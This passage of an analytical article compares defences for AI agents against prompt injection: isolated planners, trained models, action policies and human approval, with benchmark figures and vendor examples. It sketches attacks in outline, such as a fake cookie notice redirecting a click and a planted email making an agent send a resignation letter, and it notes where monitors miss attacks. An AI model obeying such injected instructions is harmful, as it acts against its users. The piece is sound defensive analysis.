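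ToolFence makes a similar compromise. It writes permissions from the user's request and sends any call that needs a new one to a separate model for review. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, another agent security benchmark, removing this review made ToolFence stricter but lowered utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no defence. The attack success rate barely changed.

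### Planning for a screen that the planner never sees

Isolation seems least suited to computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent normally takes a new screenshot after every action and uses it to decide what to do next. But the screenshot may contain an attacker's text, so an isolated planner can't look at it.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write the whole task in advance as a program with many branches. A quarantined vision model looks at the screen while the program runs. In outline, part of a plan might be:

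```
screen = describe_screen()
if check(screen, "a cookie notice covers the page"):
    click(find("the button that closes the notice"))
click(find("the search box"))
type("boiler repair")
```

`describe_screen` calls the vision model for a description of the screen, and `find` calls it for the position of a button. The `check` function has a quarantined model compare the description with the planner's guess and return yes or no. The interpreter uses that result to choose a branch. The planner never receives the button's position or any record of which branch ran.

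A plan like this has to cover many situations that never arise. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of a plan's steps were fallbacks that did not run in any given run of the task. Foerster and colleagues put common routines, such as closing cookie notices and recovering from a failed click, into the planner's standing instructions. With three attempts at each of 60 tasks, CaMeL solved 11 without this guidance or the `check` function, and 35 with both.

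In one reported evaluation, isolation retained up to 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs. This figure covers the 109 tasks the model had solved without isolation, and counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the isolated version solved 28.4%. The drop matters in practice because a user would need to know which of five plans will work before running it. A failed plan might already have deleted a file or sent a message.

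The comparison is also a little unfair to isolation, since Claude would probably not solve all 109 tasks on a second attempt. On the other hand, Foerster and colleagues limited the undefended agent to 15 steps to save time and money, and it solved 37.7% of OSWorld, well below its published score of 58.1%.

UI-TARS, a small open model, scored 24.4% on the whole benchmark without isolation and 29.0% with it, but the higher score allowed three attempts at each task. With one attempt, it would have been about 22%. On the set of 60 tasks, UI-TARS and two stronger models finished within about three points of one another after five attempts. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the planner's ability matters more than that of the model reading the screen, so better planners should reduce the performance lost to isolation.

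The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which can plan one step at a time, solved about as many tasks after five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

Attackers could still choose which of the planner's branches the agent followed. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the vision model directed the agent's click to the advertisement, which opened the attacker's website. In another, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the vision model return the wrong position. The plan included a click, so the interpreter did not stop it.

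Foerster and colleagues tried two checks against these attacks. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's code, and it stopped the first attack on one type of advertisement but not on another. The second used another model to review the answer. That model had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones, and it missed the pixel attack even when set to raise many false alarms. It also increased total token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

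An action policy would be hard to write for an agent that acts by clicking, because a click at a certain position might close a window or place an order. A payment tool has a clear meaning, so a rule can forbid payments to new accounts. Foerster and colleagues left policies out for this reason, and suggest that future systems translate clicks into meaningful actions that rules could cover.

### The work left to people

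Someone has to write the action policies and decide whether the software should refuse a forbidden action or ask the user about it. Refusing makes the agent less useful, while asking takes up the user's time.

Benchmarks tend not to measure the loss in ease of use. During the AgentDyn tests, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation before using a one-time code, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. DRIFT's developers counted every request for approval as a refusal. These choices make the tests easier to run, but the results don't show how often a real user would be interrupted, or how many failed tasks would have succeeded with a single click of approval.

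The ToolFence tests give a rough idea of how often an agent might ask its user for approval. A model that reviewed every tool call made 2.8 decisions per task. Under ToolFence, which sends for review only the calls that its existing permissions don't cover, the model made 0.9. If users made these decisions instead, someone who gave an agent 50 tasks a day would face about 45 requests under ToolFence and 140 if every call needed approval.

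People who face so many requests may begin to approve them without reading (approval fatigue). ToolFence states that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, citing a post that Anthropic published in March 2026 about its coding agent. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful reader would also accept nearly every request if almost all of them were harmless. A better test would hide harmful requests among ordinary ones and measure what share of them people catch as the number of requests grows.

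Users can reduce the interruptions by giving broader permissions, but this weakens the protection. ToolFence's developers tested permissions of different breadth on 285 unauthorised tool calls. A permission that named only the tool, the kind a user gives by choosing "always allow payments", let 89% of them through. One that also fixed where the values came from, the stage of the task and the number of uses let through less than 2%, and blocked none of the legitimate calls in the test. The size of the improvement partly reflects the choice of cases, because the developers had added calls designed to break the limits on stage and number of uses.

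### What other defences do to legitimate text

With trained defences, users don't have to write policies or approve exceptions, and the agent can change its plan. But the training can reduce the quality of the agent's answers, as IH-Challenge's training did, and it can make a model drop text that the user needs. For example, a model translating a letter might leave out *The committee asks you to reply by Friday* because it is an instruction, even though the user wants the whole letter translated.

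Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, measured this with 1,168 examples in which they inserted a question or command into a document. In one, the user asks for a list of the universities in a text, and the inserted question is which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys the insertion answers "California". One that treats it as part of the text adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. An ordinary attack test would count the last two as equally secure.

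The other tasks were counting, translation and editing. Hermon and colleagues tested four defences on Llama 3.1 8B, including DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt.

| Defence | Obeyed the insertion | Ignored it | Treated it as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| Instructional Segment Embedding | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
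| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can translate a question and also answer it, or produce something else. All four defences made the model obey fewer insertions and ignore more. DefensiveTokens dropped the inserted text about twice as often as SecAlign, though the two look almost equally secure. SecAlign also made the model better at treating commands as text, consistent with its developers' own rephrasing test.

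The problem also appeared when the inserted text was in a tool result. In 252 such cases, the SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B avoided the attacker's tool call 98.0% of the time but kept the inserted text only 31.7% of the time. Without SecAlign, the figures were 72.2% and 44.0%. GPT-5.4 avoided every attack and kept the text in 67.1% of cases, so a model can do better on both measures. The insertions were fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker might have changed the security figures considerably.

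Further training can reduce the loss. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer treating an insertion as text, then ignoring it, and lastly obeying it. On editing tasks, which this training excluded, the share of insertions that the model dropped fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed fewer than 1%.

Even so, some text will remain ambiguous, and what to do with it depends on the cost of each mistake. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of obeying an attack, and C_fid the cost of dropping legitimate text. In the simple model that Hermon and colleagues use, the system must either keep the passage and risk obeying it, or drop it. Dropping it is better on average when

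α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

Suppose losing a harmless passage costs £10 and a hijacked agent costs £990. The system should then drop any passage with more than a 1% chance of being an attack, which would remove a lot of ordinary text. If the model had no tools, like the quarantined model in an isolated agent, a hijack might cost only £30 in misleading output. The threshold would rise to 25%, and the system could keep much more of what the user asked it to read.

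## When to rely on each, and how they are combined

The cost of a hijack depends on what the hijacked model can do, so an operator may reasonably rely on training for one task and want isolation for another. The argument for making isolation the base, and adding training to it, concerns actions that nobody can undo:

1. Attackers revise their injections until one works.
2. A model trained to rank instructions still obeys some injections.
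3. Some of an agent's actions are irreversible.
4. Checks in ordinary software do not depend on the model's judgement.
5. Irreversible actions should therefore not rest on trained priority alone.

### Testing the premises

Nasr and colleagues broke most of twelve published defences by adapting their attacks, which is good evidence that a determined attacker will do the same. Most injections found on the public web so far are crude, so the assumption of a determined attacker fits less well there.

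The best evidence that training might become reliable comes from an evaluation by Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, where a classifier (a second model) reviews each tool call. Without auto mode, the average attack success rate was 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to injection.

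Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against the models under test. Zero failures in 72 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 4% of scenarios. Even after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, had built to find its weaknesses. Willison (2026) reported in late August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on Claude Code in auto mode, although the attack exploited the agent's working environment rather than planted instructions. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

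Developers can make some actions reversible. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by its maximum completed effect, meaning the most consequential thing it can do before another independent decision is required. If a coding agent can propose a change but can't merge it into the product, an injection may waste a reviewer's time without reaching customers. Leaks are harder to reverse. An agent can leak data just by fetching a web address that contains it, so even a tool that seems only to read can have a permanent effect.

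The premise about software holds for a fixed rule such as "pay only saved payees". It is weaker if a model writes the rules or if the software mislabels an attacker's text. A rule can also permit more than its author realised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security said in June 2026 that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands already on the list. In other cases, the agent's output had changed the limits of its sandbox.

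With these qualifications, the conclusion follows, but it doesn't require isolation, since an action policy or a person's approval would also satisfy it. Isolation also limits how often an attacker can test those controls, because an injection can't add calls to the plan. This is a good reason to start with isolation when the task allows it.

### The case for relying on training

Models are improving quickly, and a low failure rate may be acceptable when each failure does little harm. Let n be the number of injections an agent meets in a year, p the share it obeys, L the loss each time, and C the yearly cost of isolation in failed tasks and extra computing. If isolation prevented all of these losses, it would be worth its cost when

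n × p × L > C

The company in the earlier example, whose agent met 1,825 injections a year and obeyed 0.2% of them, should expect 3.65 hijacks a year (n × p). If each hijack costs £50 to put right, the expected loss is about £180 a year, and few companies would give up a tenth of their agent's work to avoid that. If a hijack can send £50,000 to a thief, the expected loss is about £180,000 a year.

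But the attacker has some control over both p and L. The measured p comes from past attacks, and an attacker who can choose among an agent's tools will choose the most valuable one. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that an attacker can make an agent do anything a user could ask of it. A company can count on a small L only if software prevents the agent from accessing anything more valuable. The objection is therefore sound for an agent that can only draft text or sort backed-up files, but not for one with access to a bank account.

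Isolation also prevents agents from doing some of the work people want done. CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, all of which required the agent to change its plan. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that companies' pilot projects have failed because they constrained agents so much that the agents became useless. Users may also turn off a defence that interferes with their work. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

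Human approval, the usual fallback when a rule blocks an action, looks weak in Anthropic's tests. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue. The testers might have been more careful with their own code, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But even the early rate is far too low for approval to be the only protection against an irreversible action.

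People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of permission requests. Many of those plans are presumably rejected for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the user preferring another approach. Still, an isolated planner that writes its full plan in advance gives the user something to review before the agent acts, although the plan will not show values the agent has not yet read.

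### How the two combine

Training can strengthen an isolated agent at the point where the quarantined model reads an attacker's text. Let q be the probability that an injection makes this model return a false value, and r the probability that the action policy accepts that value. The chance that one injection causes harm is

q × r

Training lowers q, the chance that the model follows an injection, and the policy lowers r, the chance that the resulting action is allowed. If q is 2% and r is 10%, one injection in 500 succeeds. But r depends on what the attacker knows, and it is close to 1 if a forger knows the approval threshold and requests a payment just under it. If the policy takes the account number only from the saved payees, r is zero for the account number, but training still has to protect other values, such as the amount. Training can't help if the invoice itself is false.

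Operators can save money by using a cheaper quarantined model without endangering the agent's plan, because the quarantined model has no tools. However, a model that follows injections easily will give the user more false summaries. The sample code in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, in this role.

When the model that chooses an agent's actions has to read untrusted text, training reduces how often it obeys an injection, and an action policy limits the damage when it does. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. An attacker submits a report with instructions to publish the project's secrets. The software enforcing the policy labels the report as untrusted, and the agent reads it, obeys and opens the file of secrets. The software allows the agent to open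 the file but then labels the conversation as private as well as untrusted. When the agent tries to post the secrets in a public comment, the software blocks the call or asks a person, because the comment tool accepts only public data. The tool that changes files cannot run because the conversation contains untrusted text.

The comment tool's settings appear to check only for private data, so an injection might still make the agent post a misleading public comment. Once the agent has read one outsider's report, the policy also treats everything later in that run as untrusted, including a harmless edit that the user wants. Better training can't reduce this drawback, because the software checks the labels and can't detect whether the model has obeyed an injection.

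Combining defences helps less when they fail on the same cases. In Anthropic's study, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. IH-Challenge's output monitor, a second copy of the defended model, removed only about two-fifths of the remaining failures. Persuasive wording has no effect on a fixed rule about where an account number came from, so such a rule should fail on different cases from a language model.

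### Which abilities an agent may hold together

An operator whose agent lacks an isolated design can still withhold abilities from it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content that direct the agent to collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this attack.

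Willison wrote this mainly for people who connect tools to an agent themselves. They can't rewrite the agent's software, and no vendor has checked their particular combination of tools. Even a single connection, such as one to GitHub, could let the agent read public bug reports from strangers, access private code and publish proposed changes. He thinks products that claim to detect 95% of attacks are inadequate.

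Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from data theft to other harmful actions. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. Meta gives three examples of how a designer might remove or restrict one:

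| Property restricted | Agent | How the design restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | Software filters what the agent reads by author |
| Sensitive access | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Changes and external communication | A travel assistant that holds the user's details | The user confirms bookings and payments, and the agent visits only addresses from trusted sources |

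An agent can also switch during a session. It might research something on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Its context may still contain an injection from the web, but it can no longer send the files to anyone outside.

The agent that pays the plumber has all three properties, so under Meta's rule a person should supervise it. Isolation is another way to achieve the rule's purpose because it divides the properties between the quarantined model and the planner, but the payment still needs an action policy.

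Fogel says both rules help limit damage but are not complete defences, and that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. An agent that reads public web pages and edits a public wiki has no private data, but an injection could make it vandalise the wiki. An agent that reads email and private files but can't send anything could still give its user a false summary. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers, and that a user may confirm a harmful action without reading it.

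### What developers recommend and ship

OpenAI has relied heavily on training for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that tests each injection on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's private reasoning, and revises the injection before finalising it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work. In one such attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The company says that firm guarantees against this kind of attack are "challenging". It advises people to use the agent without logging in to websites where possible, and to give it specific instructions.

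Two months later, OpenAI released a setting that gives a firm guarantee by removing features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker. It also turns off agent mode and other features. OpenAI extended the mode to personal accounts in June 2026 but says most users don't need it. Willison welcomed it because it cuts off external communication without relying on a model's judgement. He added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

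Anthropic has gone further in relying on models to check models. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he wants more independent confirmation that it resists injections. He doubts any classifier could catch a setup instruction that looks routine but installs a malicious package.

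In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes how Google combines training with isolation. The planner reads web pages and is trained against known attacks. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, sees only a description of each action the planner proposes, and can only approve or veto it. Google says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this arrangement. But Chrome's planner, unlike the planners in those designs, reads untrusted text. An attacker who hijacks it could influence the descriptions the critic reads, though they can't write to the critic directly.

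Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use for a task. The full design keeps separate lists of sites the agent may read and sites it may act on, though the first version tracked only sites where the agent could do both. Ordinary software makes the agent ask before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks.

Advice to companies tends to be stricter than the defaults for individual users. OpenAI's enterprise guide says that untrusted content must not be able by itself to authorise a consequential action, and that "Instructions alone are a weak defense". Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training body, who write that "The model is never the control". They recommend blocking every tool call that no rule allows, and sending high-impact actions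 to a person however confident the system is. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also emphasises limiting what a confused model can do.

### Whether anyone has adopted isolation

McKerchar claims that no mainstream agent harness has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. He names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. His article cites a study from April 2026, so he may have written it before Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework on 20 May.

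Agent Framework is a toolkit for building agents. Its security module provides provenance labels, action policies and a quarantined model, and Microsoft says it supports the dual-model pattern. Once a developer turns the module on, it hides untrusted results from the main model by default. The claim is therefore out of date if it covers toolkits as well as finished products.

It holds up better for the products McKerchar names. Microsoft and GitHub have added labels and policies to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but users have to turn on an experimental setting to get them, and the policies don't yet cover every tool. The feature tracks what the agent has read and checks its calls, but Microsoft does not describe a quarantined model in it. Agent Framework's module is also experimental, and Microsoft gives no figures for its use. Developers who look for isolation can use it, but probably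 few of the people who use agents every day have it.

### Matching the defence to the task

Not every agent needs these defences. Microsoft advises developers to use ordinary tool calls when all inputs come from one trusted source and all outputs go to one trusted destination, or when the worst outcome is a wrong answer. For other agents, the choice depends mainly on what the agent needs from untrusted text. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match map-reduce to a product recommender, and either the dual-model pattern or code-then-execute to a booking assistant.

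| What the agent needs from untrusted text | Defence | Assurance | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Isolation, with every action and value fixed by the user's request | Untrusted text can't change any action or value, if the labels are correct | The planner misunderstands the user, or the user pastes in hostile text |
| Material for an answer | A quarantined model trained to resist injections, with links and images limited to approved addresses | Firm against added actions, but only a measured failure rate for the answer's accuracy | A person acts on a misleading answer |
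| Values for actions already chosen | Isolation, provenance labels and an action policy, with a trained quarantined model | Firm limits on which actions run and where protected values come from | A false value that the policy accepts, such as an inflated amount |
| The choice of the next action | A trained model within a sandbox and an action policy, with approval for irreversible actions | Firm only for what the software forbids, and a measured failure rate for everything else | A harmful action that the policy allows or a person approves without reading |
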